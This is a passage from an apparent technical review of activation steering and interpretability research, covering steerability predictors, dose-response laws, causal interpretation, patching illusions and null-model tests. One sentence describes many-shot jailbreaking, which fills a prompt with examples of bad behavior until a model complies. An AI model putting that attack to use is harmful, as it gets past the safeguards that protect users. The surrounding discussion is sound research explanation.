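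Chlenski and colleagues propose measuring how well an open model can stand in for a closed one. They asked 11 models yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model leaned towards yes. Then they removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much the leaning changed. For each pair of models, they computed r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers explained by a linear fit to the other's.

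The median r² between models was 0.72 for their answers, 0.45 for the effects of removing a sentence, and 0.17 for the effects of removing a single word. Two models can therefore give the same answer because of different parts of the text. Some of the agreement on answers arises only because models that are usually right both lean towards yes when yes is correct. Among questions with the same correct answer, agreement on answers was about as low as agreement on the effects of removing a sentence.

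An open model can still be a good guide to another model's behavior in particular cases. When one sentence strongly supported Qwen2.5 14B's answer, that sentence was also the most influential one for GPT-4o 82% of the time. Picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have been right 63% of the time. On the remaining questions, the prediction from Qwen was right only 47% of the time. A researcher can tell the two kinds of question apart from Qwen's responses alone, and so can tell when to trust the prediction.

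These experiments changed the input, so they don't show whether a steering vector would have similar effects in two models. They also need token probabilities, which users couldn't get from the Claude and GPT-5 models, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave those models out.

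## Attempts to predict an intervention's effect in advance

Predicting a steering vector's effect would mean estimating from earlier measurements whether it will work, how strongly to apply it and how much damage it will do. An operator who can try twenty strengths on an open model and keep the best one may not need such a prediction, but trials become expensive when people have to rate the replies, and they only show what works on the cases tried. Bridge designers can't choose a design by building and testing twenty bridges, which is why Shaw's standard requires analysis that predicts how the finished product will behave.

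Researchers use "predict" to mean different things. Some fit a curve to results they already have. Others show that a quantity measured before steering correlates with the effect across many behaviors. A forecast is harder, because it applies a fixed rule to a case that wasn't used to make the rule. Someone who has measured the effect at strengths 1 and 2 can probably forecast it at 1.5, but forecasting it for a behavior that nobody has steered is harder.

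### Whether the examples agree

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues looked for warning signs of unreliable steering in the examples used to compute a CAA vector (*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2025). They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets, computing each vector from 250 pairs and testing it on 500 questions.

They first varied the prompts that supplied the activations. A prompt could contain an answer already filled in, an instruction for or against the behavior, five solved examples, or any combination of these, which gives seven types. All seven produced vectors that worked on average, and none was clearly best. But depending on the type, the vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on 29 to 43% of test questions. In individual datasets, that share ranged from 3 to 50%.

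Vectors from different prompt types often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Braun's longer master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also reports that behaviors that were easy to steer with one prompt type were usually easy to steer with the others, but results for individual questions agreed much less. Changing the prompt type therefore seems to affect which questions go wrong more than how many. Ye and colleagues found much larger differences between sources of activations, but they scored free-form writing rather than the choice of an answer.

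Braun and colleagues then measured how well the pairs agreed. For each pair, they took the difference dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ and computed its cosine similarity with the mean of all the differences, which is the steering vector v. Suppose one dataset has the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), and another has (1, 3) and (1, −3). All four have the same length. The first two average to (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with that mean. The other two mostly cancel, so they average to (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with it.

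Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions that moved backward. The difference in average effect may be partly due to the length of v. When the differences cancel, v becomes shorter, so a strength of 1 gives a smaller push even if the direction is right. In the thesis, a typical difference was about twice as long as v in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. A shorter vector wouldn't by itself make more questions move backward, so the result on backward movement is better evidence that the direction matters.

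Agreement can help someone guess which behaviors are steerable, but raising it by rewriting the prompts doesn't seem to improve the vector. In the thesis, pairs that differed only in their instructions agreed so well that ten of them gave nearly the same vector as 500 did, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 for most datasets. They probably agreed this well because every pair contained the same two instructions. Yet the resulting vectors steered no better than the others. Braun suggests that agreement and steerability may both result from the model representing the behavior along a single direction.

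### Signal and noise

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested several such measures on newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Their 38 datasets covered personas, truthfulness and safety. The measure that did best was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖² / (V⁺ + V⁻)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean activations of the positive and negative examples, and V⁺ and V⁻ are their variances, each summed over all entries of the activation. The numerator is the squared length of the CAA vector.

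If activations have only two entries and the means of the positive and negative examples differ by (3, 4), the signal is 9 + 16 = 25. If the variances of the two entries are 6 and 4 for the positive examples and 10 and 5 for the negative ones, the noise is 6 + 4 + 10 + 5 = 25, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 1. If the examples were spread twice as widely around the same means, every variance would be four times as large and the ratio would fall to 0.25.

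Each combination of dataset and layer counted as one case. Across all six models, the correlation between the ratio and steerability (the slope of the model's preference as steering strength rises) was 0.76, so the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variance. This is a strong result for such a simple formula, but the typical error of a straight-line prediction would still be √(1 − 0.58), or about 65%, of the error from guessing the average every time.

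The correlation stayed at 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai removed differences between datasets, and after they removed differences between layers. The vector's length didn't fully explain it either. On the persona datasets, the full ratio did better than its numerator alone in five of the six models. Braun and colleagues' measure, the average agreement between the pairs and the vector, did nearly as well as the ratio.

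To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations with a known concept direction. Each activation was a sum of this direction and a random selection of others, and the positive and negative examples differed only in how much of the concept direction they tended to contain. In each of 6,000 runs, they made a CAA vector from 400 pairs and measured its cosine similarity with the concept direction. The rank correlation between this similarity and the ratio was 0.91. The ratio was only weakly related to the number of other active directions (−0.33) and unrelated to how much the directions overlapped.

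A high ratio therefore seems to mean that the subtraction gives the right direction. But the artificial test didn't use a language model, so it can't show that moving along this direction changes what a model writes. Bhattarai and Alhanai also warn that their evidence is correlational and that some third factor could produce both a high ratio and good steering. They tested only CAA on multiple-choice questions and did not check whether the steered models still wrote fluently.

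They also report no forecasts for datasets left out of the analysis, though they could make some with their existing data by fitting the line on 37 datasets and predicting the slope for the remaining one. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) includes a similar check in its design for SAE features. It uses cross-validation, fitting a rule on some cases and scoring it on others, to test whether measurements made before steering predict the strength a feature needs. It also compares the results with 1,000 random shuffles of the data.

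### Whether the model's last step can read the concept

Steering at a layer can fail even when the two groups of examples are easy to tell apart there. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained a simple classifier that separated them with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

Billa's alternative needs no training. It uses the logit lens, which takes the activation at a middle layer and compares it with each vocabulary entry, as the model normally does after the last layer. For a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", the test is whether "France" already gets the highest score. A layer's accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right token scores highest.

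The reasoning is that an added vector has to pass through the same final step, so steering should work if that step converts the vector into a higher logit for the target token. It should fail if the step raises the logits of unrelated tokens instead, even when a classifier can detect the concept.

Billa tested this on 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible answers. The highest accuracy at any layer predicted the largest steering effect with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Accuracy in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters also predicted the effects in Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.85, so an operator could screen concepts on a small model first.

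These correlations partly reflect easy cases, since steering nearly always fails for concepts that the final step can't read at all. Among sets with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models but stayed above 0.8 on Qwen 7B and Llama 8B. In a more varied collection, where the sets also differed in format and number of answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant. An operator's concepts are likely to be at least as varied.

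The same measure can also be used to choose which layer to steer. On Gemma 2 2B, steering at the layer with the highest accuracy gave at least 99.7% of the best possible effect for four of five types of task, but only 0.1% for geography. All the layers chosen this way were near the end of the model, while Raj's best layers for behaviors such as sycophancy were mostly in the first half. The rule may therefore apply mainly to single-token answers.

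### How the effect grows with strength

Once a vector works, an operator still has to choose its strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived laws for this choice, much as pharmacologists relate a drug's dose to its effect. They started from a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of tokens and training has matched the data perfectly. They then proved how a difference-in-means vector changes the output as α rises:

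- The probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.
- The probability of most single tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens outside the concept reach their peak at a lower strength than tokens within it.
- The model's average loss, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rises with the square of α near zero.

Training has already brought the loss to a minimum, so a small intervention in any direction raises it, and doubling the intervention's strength roughly quadruples the increase. If a strength of 0.5 raises the loss by 0.01, a strength of 1 should raise it by about 0.04, provided both strengths are small.

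They also proved that at very high strengths, a real transformer's output depends on the vector and no longer on the prompt, and the loss levels off. This happens because the model rescales its activations before the final step, and when αv is large enough, it makes up nearly all of the rescaled activations.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on eleven models and twelve concepts. The peaks and the initial rise in loss appeared consistently. At a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens for "joy" included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". The S-shaped curve appeared less consistently, because at some strengths punctuation became the most likely next token and the text broke down.

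These laws describe the general shape of the relationship between steering strength and its effects, but don't give specific values. The operator with the "formal" vector could have used them to predict that the text would collapse at some strength, but not that this strength lay between 2 and 4. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength where the output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the setting that expresses the concept most without raising the loss too far. The operator still has to search, but over a narrower range.

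The curve's position also depends on the prompt. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) points out that the theory gives this position for only one context at a time and doesn't compare contexts. An operator who has tuned a vector on chat messages therefore can't use the theory to find the right strength for when the model works as an agent.

### Adding prompts and vectors in log-odds

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) compare contexts for one kind of prompt. They showed models a series of questions answered in line with a persona, such as a psychopathic one, and then asked a new question. They varied the number of examples, N, from 0 to 128, and added a CAA vector for the persona at different strengths.

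Their account treats the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses, that the persona applies and that it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing some evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by a factor for how well the evidence fits. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. If p is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + aα + γN^κ

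Here b is the model's tendency without examples or steering, a is the effect of one unit of steering strength, and γ sets the weight of the examples. The exponent κ is below 1 because each new example adds less than the one before.

The vector has its own term on the assumption that the model computes the persona's log-odds as a linear function of its activations, w · h + c. Adding αv to h would then change the log-odds by α(w · v), whatever the value of h, so the shift from steering should be the same with any number of examples.

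Suppose b is −4, γ is 1, κ is 0.5, and a vector with a = 2 is added at a strength of 1.

| Examples | Log-odds without vector | Probability | Log-odds with vector | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | −2 | 12% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% | 6 | 99.8% |

The vector always adds 2 to the log-odds, but it raises the probability by 10 points with no examples, 38 points with four, and less than 2 points with 64. Someone who tested it only on an empty prompt would badly underestimate its effect in a conversation that already leaned towards the persona.

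The equation also gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

N* = (−(b + aα) / γ)^(1/κ)

In the table, this point is 16 without the vector and 4 with it. Near this point, a few more examples or a slightly stronger vector can change the behavior abruptly. Bigelow and colleagues connect this to many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of bad behavior until the model behaves the same way.

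To test the equation, they divided the steering strengths into ten groups, fitted a, b, γ and κ on nine of them, and predicted the results for the tenth. On Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 over five personas. For the crossover points N*, it was 0.97. The equation did about as well on Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B, although the correlation for Qwen's crossover points was lower, at 0.91. For traits that models readily show without steering, such as an interest in science, the correlation for probabilities fell to 0.87.

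This is the best quantitative forecast of steering so far, but it was tested only on new steering strengths. The researchers had already measured the same persona in the same model at other strengths, many of them close by. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a constant error, since predictions that were all 10 points too low would still correlate perfectly with the results. And the equation doesn't predict whether a vector will work in the first place, which matters because steering had no clear effect in some models, including Phi-4-mini.

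The equation also holds only over a limited range of steering strengths, from −3 to 3 for three of the personas on Llama 3.1 8B and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Outside this range, the probability of an answer that fits the persona drifts to 50%, even after many examples. This is probably because the model's answers no longer depend on the question, as in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' result for very high strengths. "Yes" fits the persona on half of the questions and "no" on the other half, so such a model would fit the persona half of the time.

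### From averages to single replies

Bigelow and colleagues fitted their equation to average behavior. The equation assumes that a vector shifts every input by the same amount, and although many inputs move backward instead, it can still describe the average. Its parameter a is close to the average slope, which Bhattarai and Alhanai's ratio is meant to predict from the examples alone. Researchers could therefore estimate a from the ratio and use the equation to forecast the effect for a persona they have never steered. They would also need b, which they can measure without steering, and a few unsteered runs with examples to find γ and κ.

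*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) proposes a check early in a single reply. Its method, SteerBoost, generates the first few tokens with the steering vector switched on, then runs the same tokens through the unsteered model. Since both runs process identical text, any difference between their activations comes from the vector. A classifier uses these differences to predict how the steering will turn out before the model writes the rest. Because the method needs the start of a steered reply, it is closer to an early test than to a prediction made before steering begins. It could still let an operator stop a reply that is going wrong before it is complete.

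### Nothing comparable for wording

The Bayesian equation accounts for a prompt only through the number of examples it contains. It has no term for an instruction's wording, and the prompting studies described so far offer no comparable way to predict the effect of wording. FormatSpread has to try layouts to find the good ones, and the Wharton group could not tell beforehand on which questions a prompt would help. One obstacle is that wording has no obvious scale from "Please answer" to "I order you to answer", whereas researchers can raise a vector's strength in small steps.

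Chlenski and colleagues came closest to a forecast when they used an open model to predict which sentence in a passage would most affect GPT-4o's answer. Researchers could test rewordings in the same way, by measuring each rewording's effect on an open model and writing down a prediction for a closed model before running the closed model.

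## Theory and statistical tests of what an intervention proves about causes

Even a correct forecast doesn't show what caused the effect. A falling barometer predicts storms well, but moving its needle doesn't cause one. The philosopher James Woodward bases his account of causes on this difference. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, sets out the interventionist view that X causes Y if changing only X would change Y.

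The word "alone" matters even when someone changes X on purpose. Suppose a doctor gives patients a useless drug (X) and they recover (Y) because being treated raised their hopes. To rule out such cases, Woodward sets four conditions for an intervention on X. It must fix X completely, overriding whatever normally determines it. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as giving the drug did by raising the patients' hopes. It must not result from anything that affects Y by such a route. And it must leave Y's other causes as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from X to Y.

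Most of this is easy with a language model, because researchers control the input and can rerun the model with everything else unchanged. The hard part is making sure that the intervention acts only through X.

### Interventions that change several things at once

If X is the exact text of a prompt or the list of numbers added at one layer, replacing it is a very clean intervention. So researchers can usually support the output claim, which is only that the intervention changed what the model wrote.

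Causal claims are harder to test when the cause is politeness, because nobody can change how polite a prompt is without changing its words, and those words may have other effects. In Kumar and Dobariya's experiment on tone, the polite prompt also contained an instruction to evaluate the question carefully. This made it a bundled treatment, which changes several possible causes together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view among some statisticians and epidemiologists that a causal claim is unclear when people could change the cause in many ways and get different results. "Politeness raises accuracy" may be such a claim, since adding "please" and adding a sentence of thanks need not have the same effect.

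Researchers can separate the effect of a prompt's tone from the effects of its other features by randomizing those features. Suppose politeness raises accuracy by 1 point and an instruction to be careful raises it by 3. A polite prompt with the instruction will then beat a rude prompt without it by 4 points. If they instead write 20 polite and 20 rude prompts and put the instruction in a random half of each group, it adds 1.5 points to both averages, and the difference is 1 point. This works only for features that can vary separately from tone. If the polite prompts are always longer, the difference still includes any effect of length.

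A steering vector can also combine several properties. If it was built by contrasting formal examples with casual ones, and the formal examples were longer, its effect on the reply could come from either formality or length.

Some side effects, however, are not flaws in the experiment. Woodward's fourth condition exempts causes that lie between X and Y. If a vector raises formality and formality then makes replies longer, the extra length is an effect of formality. The planted couplings that Hahm and colleagues studied may be of this kind, since the second behavior still appeared after they had removed its direction from the vector. Such side effects are inconvenient for an operator, but they don't show that the vector is mislabeled.

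*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) shows how much a second route can matter. It compares CAA vectors with random vectors of the same length while varying how the answers are encoded. The average standardized effect was 4.94 with the original answer labels and zero with the labels reversed. The vectors probably carried both the behavior and the label that had accompanied it in the examples, so reversing the labels made the two push toward opposite answers. The effect was 5.49 for direct answers, so the vectors carried more than labels.

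Woodward discusses the same kind of cancellation, in which X raises Y directly and lowers it by the same amount through Z. Changing X then has no total effect on Y, although X is still a direct cause of Y. A researcher has to hold Z fixed while changing X to detect the direct effect.

Adding a vector also differs from deleting a direction. Woodward calls an intervention "soft" if it adds a new influence on X and leaves X's usual causes in place. Adding αv is soft because the activation still depends on the prompt. Deleting a direction, or ablation, is "hard" because it sets the activation along that direction to a fixed value whatever the prompt contains. Ablation can therefore show whether the model's behavior depends on the prompt's influence on the concept.

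### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that for any steering vector, infinitely many others have the same effect. If so, the vector is not identifiable in the statistical sense, meaning that experiments on the output can't single it out.

Their argument starts from the fact that a small push changes the logits roughly in proportion to its size:

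logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJv

The Jacobian J is a table with a row for every vocabulary entry and a column for every entry of the activation. Each number in it tells how fast one logit rises as one entry of the activation rises. Now suppose there is a vector v₀ that has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does, to first order. All the vectors with no effect together form the null space of J.

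Take a model with one output, two activation entries and J = (1, 0), so that only the first entry matters. The vectors v = (1, 1) and v′ = (1, −5) both raise the output by 1. Their cosine similarity is

(1 · 1 + 1 · (−5)) / (√2 · √26) ≈ −0.55

so they point in broadly opposite directions. Trying more strengths doesn't help to tell them apart, because each raises the output by α at every strength.

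Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They made a vector v for each trait from 50 pairs of prompts and steered at the middle layer. Then they added a random vector at right angles to v and compared the replies to 100 new prompts with those steered by v alone. Classifiers scored how strongly each reply showed the trait. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen.

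They also compared v with a second vector, the main direction in which the activations varied. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but d stayed below 0.27. For sentiment on Llama, the two vectors pointed in roughly opposite directions but gave scores only 0.19 standard deviations apart. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that behavior alone doesn't justify claiming that a vector represents a concept.

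### Problems with the proof and the tests

The algebra is correct for a single J, but J depends on the prompt. Suppose a second prompt has J = (0, 1). On that prompt, v raises the output by 1 and v′ lowers it by 5. The paper defines two vectors as equivalent only if they have the same effect on all prompts, so v₀ would have to lie in the null space of every prompt's J. Adding prompts can shrink the set of such vectors but not enlarge it, and the set might contain only zero. Models have far more vocabulary entries than activation entries, so the dimensions of J don't guarantee a nonzero vector in its null space even for one prompt.

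The researchers estimated the null space of J, rather than measuring it, from how activations varied across 200 prompts. They found that Llama's activations mostly varied along about 60 of 4,096 directions. This shows where activations normally go, but J describes what would happen if they went elsewhere, so pushing them along a direction in which they never ordinarily vary could still have a large effect. Also, if the researchers recorded one activation per prompt, 200 prompts could show variation along at most 200 directions in any model. They acknowledge that they haven't verified the link between the two null spaces.

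The main test may also have changed v too little. The added random vector had a length of 1, and the paper doesn't report the length of v. If v had a length of 10, adding the random vector would have left its direction almost unchanged (a cosine similarity of 0.995 between the old and new vectors), so nearly equal scores would be unsurprising.

In a stronger test, described in an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector as long as v and measured the logits directly. The added vector moved the logits 0.54 to 1.05 times as far as v had, whereas a vector in the null space wouldn't have moved them at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize instead that adding the perpendicular vector moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But replacing v is a bigger change, because v and a random vector are nearly at right angles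 in a high-dimensional space, and going from one to the other covers √2 times the length of v. A model equally sensitive to every direction would give a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the figures for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73.

Equal scores could also mean that neither vector did much, since d would be close to zero for any two vectors that left sentiment unchanged. The researchers write that steering reliably shifted behavior, and they chart the scores at strengths from 0 to 3, but their effect sizes only compare one steered model with another. Calculating d between each steered model and the unsteered one would settle this. In one later test, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which the researchers attribute to greater variance in the classifiers' scores. That explanation is doubtful because d is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, so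 more variance would normally make it smaller.

A weaker version of the conclusion still holds. Most steering experiments record a single number for each question, such as how strongly the model favors one answer over another, so J has only one row per question. With 500 questions and 4,096 activation entries, at least 4,096 − 500 = 3,596 independent directions leave all 500 numbers unchanged, to first order. Infinitely many vectors would therefore have passed the same test as v. Testing on new questions can distinguish some of these vectors, so held-out prompts provide evidence about causes as well as about whether a result generalizes.

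This limits interpretation more than control. If v and v′ both make replies formal on the prompts an operator cares about, the operator can use either. But a researcher who monitors the model by reading its activations has to choose between them. For the activation h = (2, 3), the reading is 2 + 3 = 5 along v and 2 − 15 = −13 along v′. The first would indicate formality and the second informality, although both vectors steered equally well when J was (1, 0).

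### A patch that works through an unused route

Researchers who want to find where a model stores a piece of information often use activation patching. They run the model on input A, save an activation, and insert it while the model processes input B. If the model then answers as though it had read A, the activation seems to carry the information. Subspace patching replaces only the part along one direction v of length 1:

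h′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can produce the right answer through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Its smallest example is a network that turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third. The output always equals x, which comes from the third entry. The first entry also equals x but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output but is always zero.

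Suppose we now run the network on 1 and patch in the activation for 5 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activation (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly because it takes the difference between the inputs from an entry that nothing reads and writes it into one that the network otherwise never uses, not because the network stores x along v.

The same thing can happen in a real model. The feed-forward network in each layer of GPT-2 Small expands the activation to 3,072 entries and then compresses it to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on anything later. This null space certainly exists, because the compression is the same for every prompt. Makelov and colleagues had GPT-2 complete sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The right answer is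 "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They used an algorithm to find the direction that best carried the order of the two names, judging each direction by how patching it changed the model's preference between them. The table shows how much patching reduced the preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Inside layer 8's feed-forward network | Activation after layer 8 |
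|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction from the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Inside the feed-forward network, patching one direction had a large effect, while patching the full activation slightly helped the model get the name right. Removing the null-space part of the direction eliminated most of its effect. After layer 8, where earlier work had suggested the information would be, all three patches had fairly similar effects.

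Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that even the good direction in the small network, (0, 0, 1), fails the null-space check. When its null-space part is removed, patching from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the predicted name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In a further experiment on factual knowledge, the original study trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction could have been specific to that pair.

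The objection about the small network is a good reason not to rely on the null-space check alone. The 4.2% figure is less decisive, because Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a model can share a task, and that three parts that each shifted the log-odds this much would together change the answer.

Neither point explains why one direction should have a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses this comparison as its test and finds that even the validated direction fails to some extent, with an effect of 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole activation. An algorithm that searches for a large effect can find one larger than the model ever produces by itself. This is a particular concern for steering vectors trained to change the output. CAA computes its vector by subtraction, without measuring the effect, but researchers still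 choose the layer and strength that work best.

According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), the dispute is also about how common such cases are in practice. It reports that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) found that several kinds of intervention commonly push activations outside their natural range, and examined when this is harmless. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, classifies an activation outside the normal range as "harmless" if patching it changes the output by less than a tenth of the original difference, and "pernicious" otherwise. Applied to steering, this rule would label almost any strong vector that works "pernicious". An operator could ignore the warning, but it is appropriate for anyone who wants to make the natural-use claim, that the model relies on the concept when nobody is steering.

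### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The scan covered so many points that some seemed to respond by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for that.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from language models and other networks. Researchers have found plausible explanations in networks whose weights were random, including readable concepts and apparently meaningful SAE features. The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

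- Estimation error: the result depends on the random seed, the sample or the number of things tested.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a researcher looks for a single direction and the model doesn't have one.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well, like v and v′.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, a classifier can read a concept from the activations, and the researcher concludes that the model uses it.

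Better statistics can reduce estimation error, and the paper proposes null models mainly for the mismatch. A researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and gets a score T, such as a classifier's accuracy. The researcher then repeats it on B copies of the network with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 copies match or beat the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, p is 1/101. The test is valid with any number of copies, but with 20 the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

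Comparing models with randomized copies of themselves changed the results of some standard analyses. Classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than chance from every layer of BERT, an older language model. But no layer was significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomized copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than their randomized counterparts. Words already differ in their embeddings, and much of that information survives random layers, so a classifier can learn which words go with which label without help from the model's training.

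Such a test undermines only the claim that training created the sentiment information. The classifiers did read sentiment from the trained model, so the information was there.

### Several routes to the same answer

Non-identifiability is harder to fix, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces it to two sources. One is underspecification, where the data are too weak to show which explanation is right. It mainly affects methods that read information from a model, and the usual remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for instance only simple ones.

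The other is overdetermination, where the model itself contains several routes that are each enough to produce the output. Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two components A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Ablating either component alone changes nothing, because the other still carries the signal. "The model uses A" and "the model uses B" therefore both fit, and a preference for simple explanations doesn't help choose between them. But setting A to 1 while X is 0 changes the output to 1, which refutes the explanation that only B matters. Doing the same with B refutes the explanation that only A matters, so a correct explanation must include both components.

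The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem in genetics, where backup genes can hide a gene's effect. If a second gene becomes active when geneticists switch off the first, the trait doesn't change. They have to keep the second gene inactive while they vary the first.

If ablating a direction has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, because other components may compensate. Such backups might explain why Srivastav could remove the language axis from early layers without changing the language of the reply, although the axis may not matter there. In a large model, nobody knows beforehand which components back each other up, so researchers can't be sure they have ablated the right combination.

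### Choosing a null model for steering

A randomized network is a good comparison for a classifier but less useful for a steering vector, because the randomized network can't write a formal letter with or without steering. A better comparison for steering keeps the trained model and uses a vector that lacks the concept, most commonly a random vector of the same length.

One random vector isn't enough for a control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random vector shifted the outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. The intended vector had a much larger effect, between 18 and 34 points depending on direction and strength, but the paper acknowledges that one random vector can't represent all the others. Raj drew 20 for each control, which is better, though he treats comparisons with the extremes of such a small sample as descriptive, since under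 the formula for p, reaching a p-value of 0.025 would take at least 39 random vectors.

A random vector may also be too weak a control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models with function vectors, which summarize worked examples of a task, and compared them with other directions of equal length. In Llama, the right vector had a normalized effect of 0.82, and none of the four alternatives exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, the right vector had an effect of 0.54 and a random one 0.18, but three other structured directions had effects between 0.61 and 0.67. The random comparison in Qwen supports the claim that the vector changes the output, but the structured comparisons undermine the claim that it does so because it carries this task.

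Raj's control with shuffled pairs is stricter because it comes from the same examples as the steering vector. His CAA vectors beat it, but he concludes only that the effect is specific to the direction, not that the direction is the model's unique representation of the behavior.

### Which design supports which claim

The table matches each design to the output claim, the natural-use claim, or the concept claim, which is that the output changed because the named concept changed.

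| Design | Strongest claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized wording: many prompts per condition, with other features varied separately | Output claim about a feature of the wording, such as politeness | Features that always accompany it, such as length |
| Dose-response: one vector at several strengths | Output claim, including the shape of the effect | Other vectors with the same curve |
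| Random vectors: many, each as long as the steering vector | Output claim about this direction, not just any push of that size | Whether vectors for other concepts work equally well |
| Held-out prompts: new questions, formats and answer labels | Output claim for new inputs, and some support for the concept claim if the new prompts separate the concept from what usually accompanies it | Anything that still accompanies the concept in the new prompts |
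| Randomized network: the same analysis on copies with random weights | Part of the concept claim, that training made the concept easier to read | Whether the model uses what a classifier can read |
| Ablation: removing the direction from the unsteered model, compared with an equally large random change | Natural-use claim, if the behavior disappears and other abilities remain | Backup routes, if the behavior doesn't change |

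## Audits of whether prompting and steering studies can be repeated

All of these designs compare some runs of a model with others, so they can't support a causal claim if the results change whenever someone does the runs again. Repeating a run means giving the same model the same input under the same settings. Reproducing a study means getting its published results from its own materials, such as its prompts, code and saved replies. Replicating a conclusion means testing it on new data or other models. A model may word every reply differently and still get 80% of the questions right each time. Reproducing a study's results exactly doesn't rule out a scoring error in the study.

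### Different answers at temperature zero

Researchers who want repeatable runs usually set the temperature to zero. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before applying softmax. With two tokens whose logits are 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 99.995% at T = 0.1. At zero, the software picks the token with the largest logit, so the same prompt should always get the same reply.

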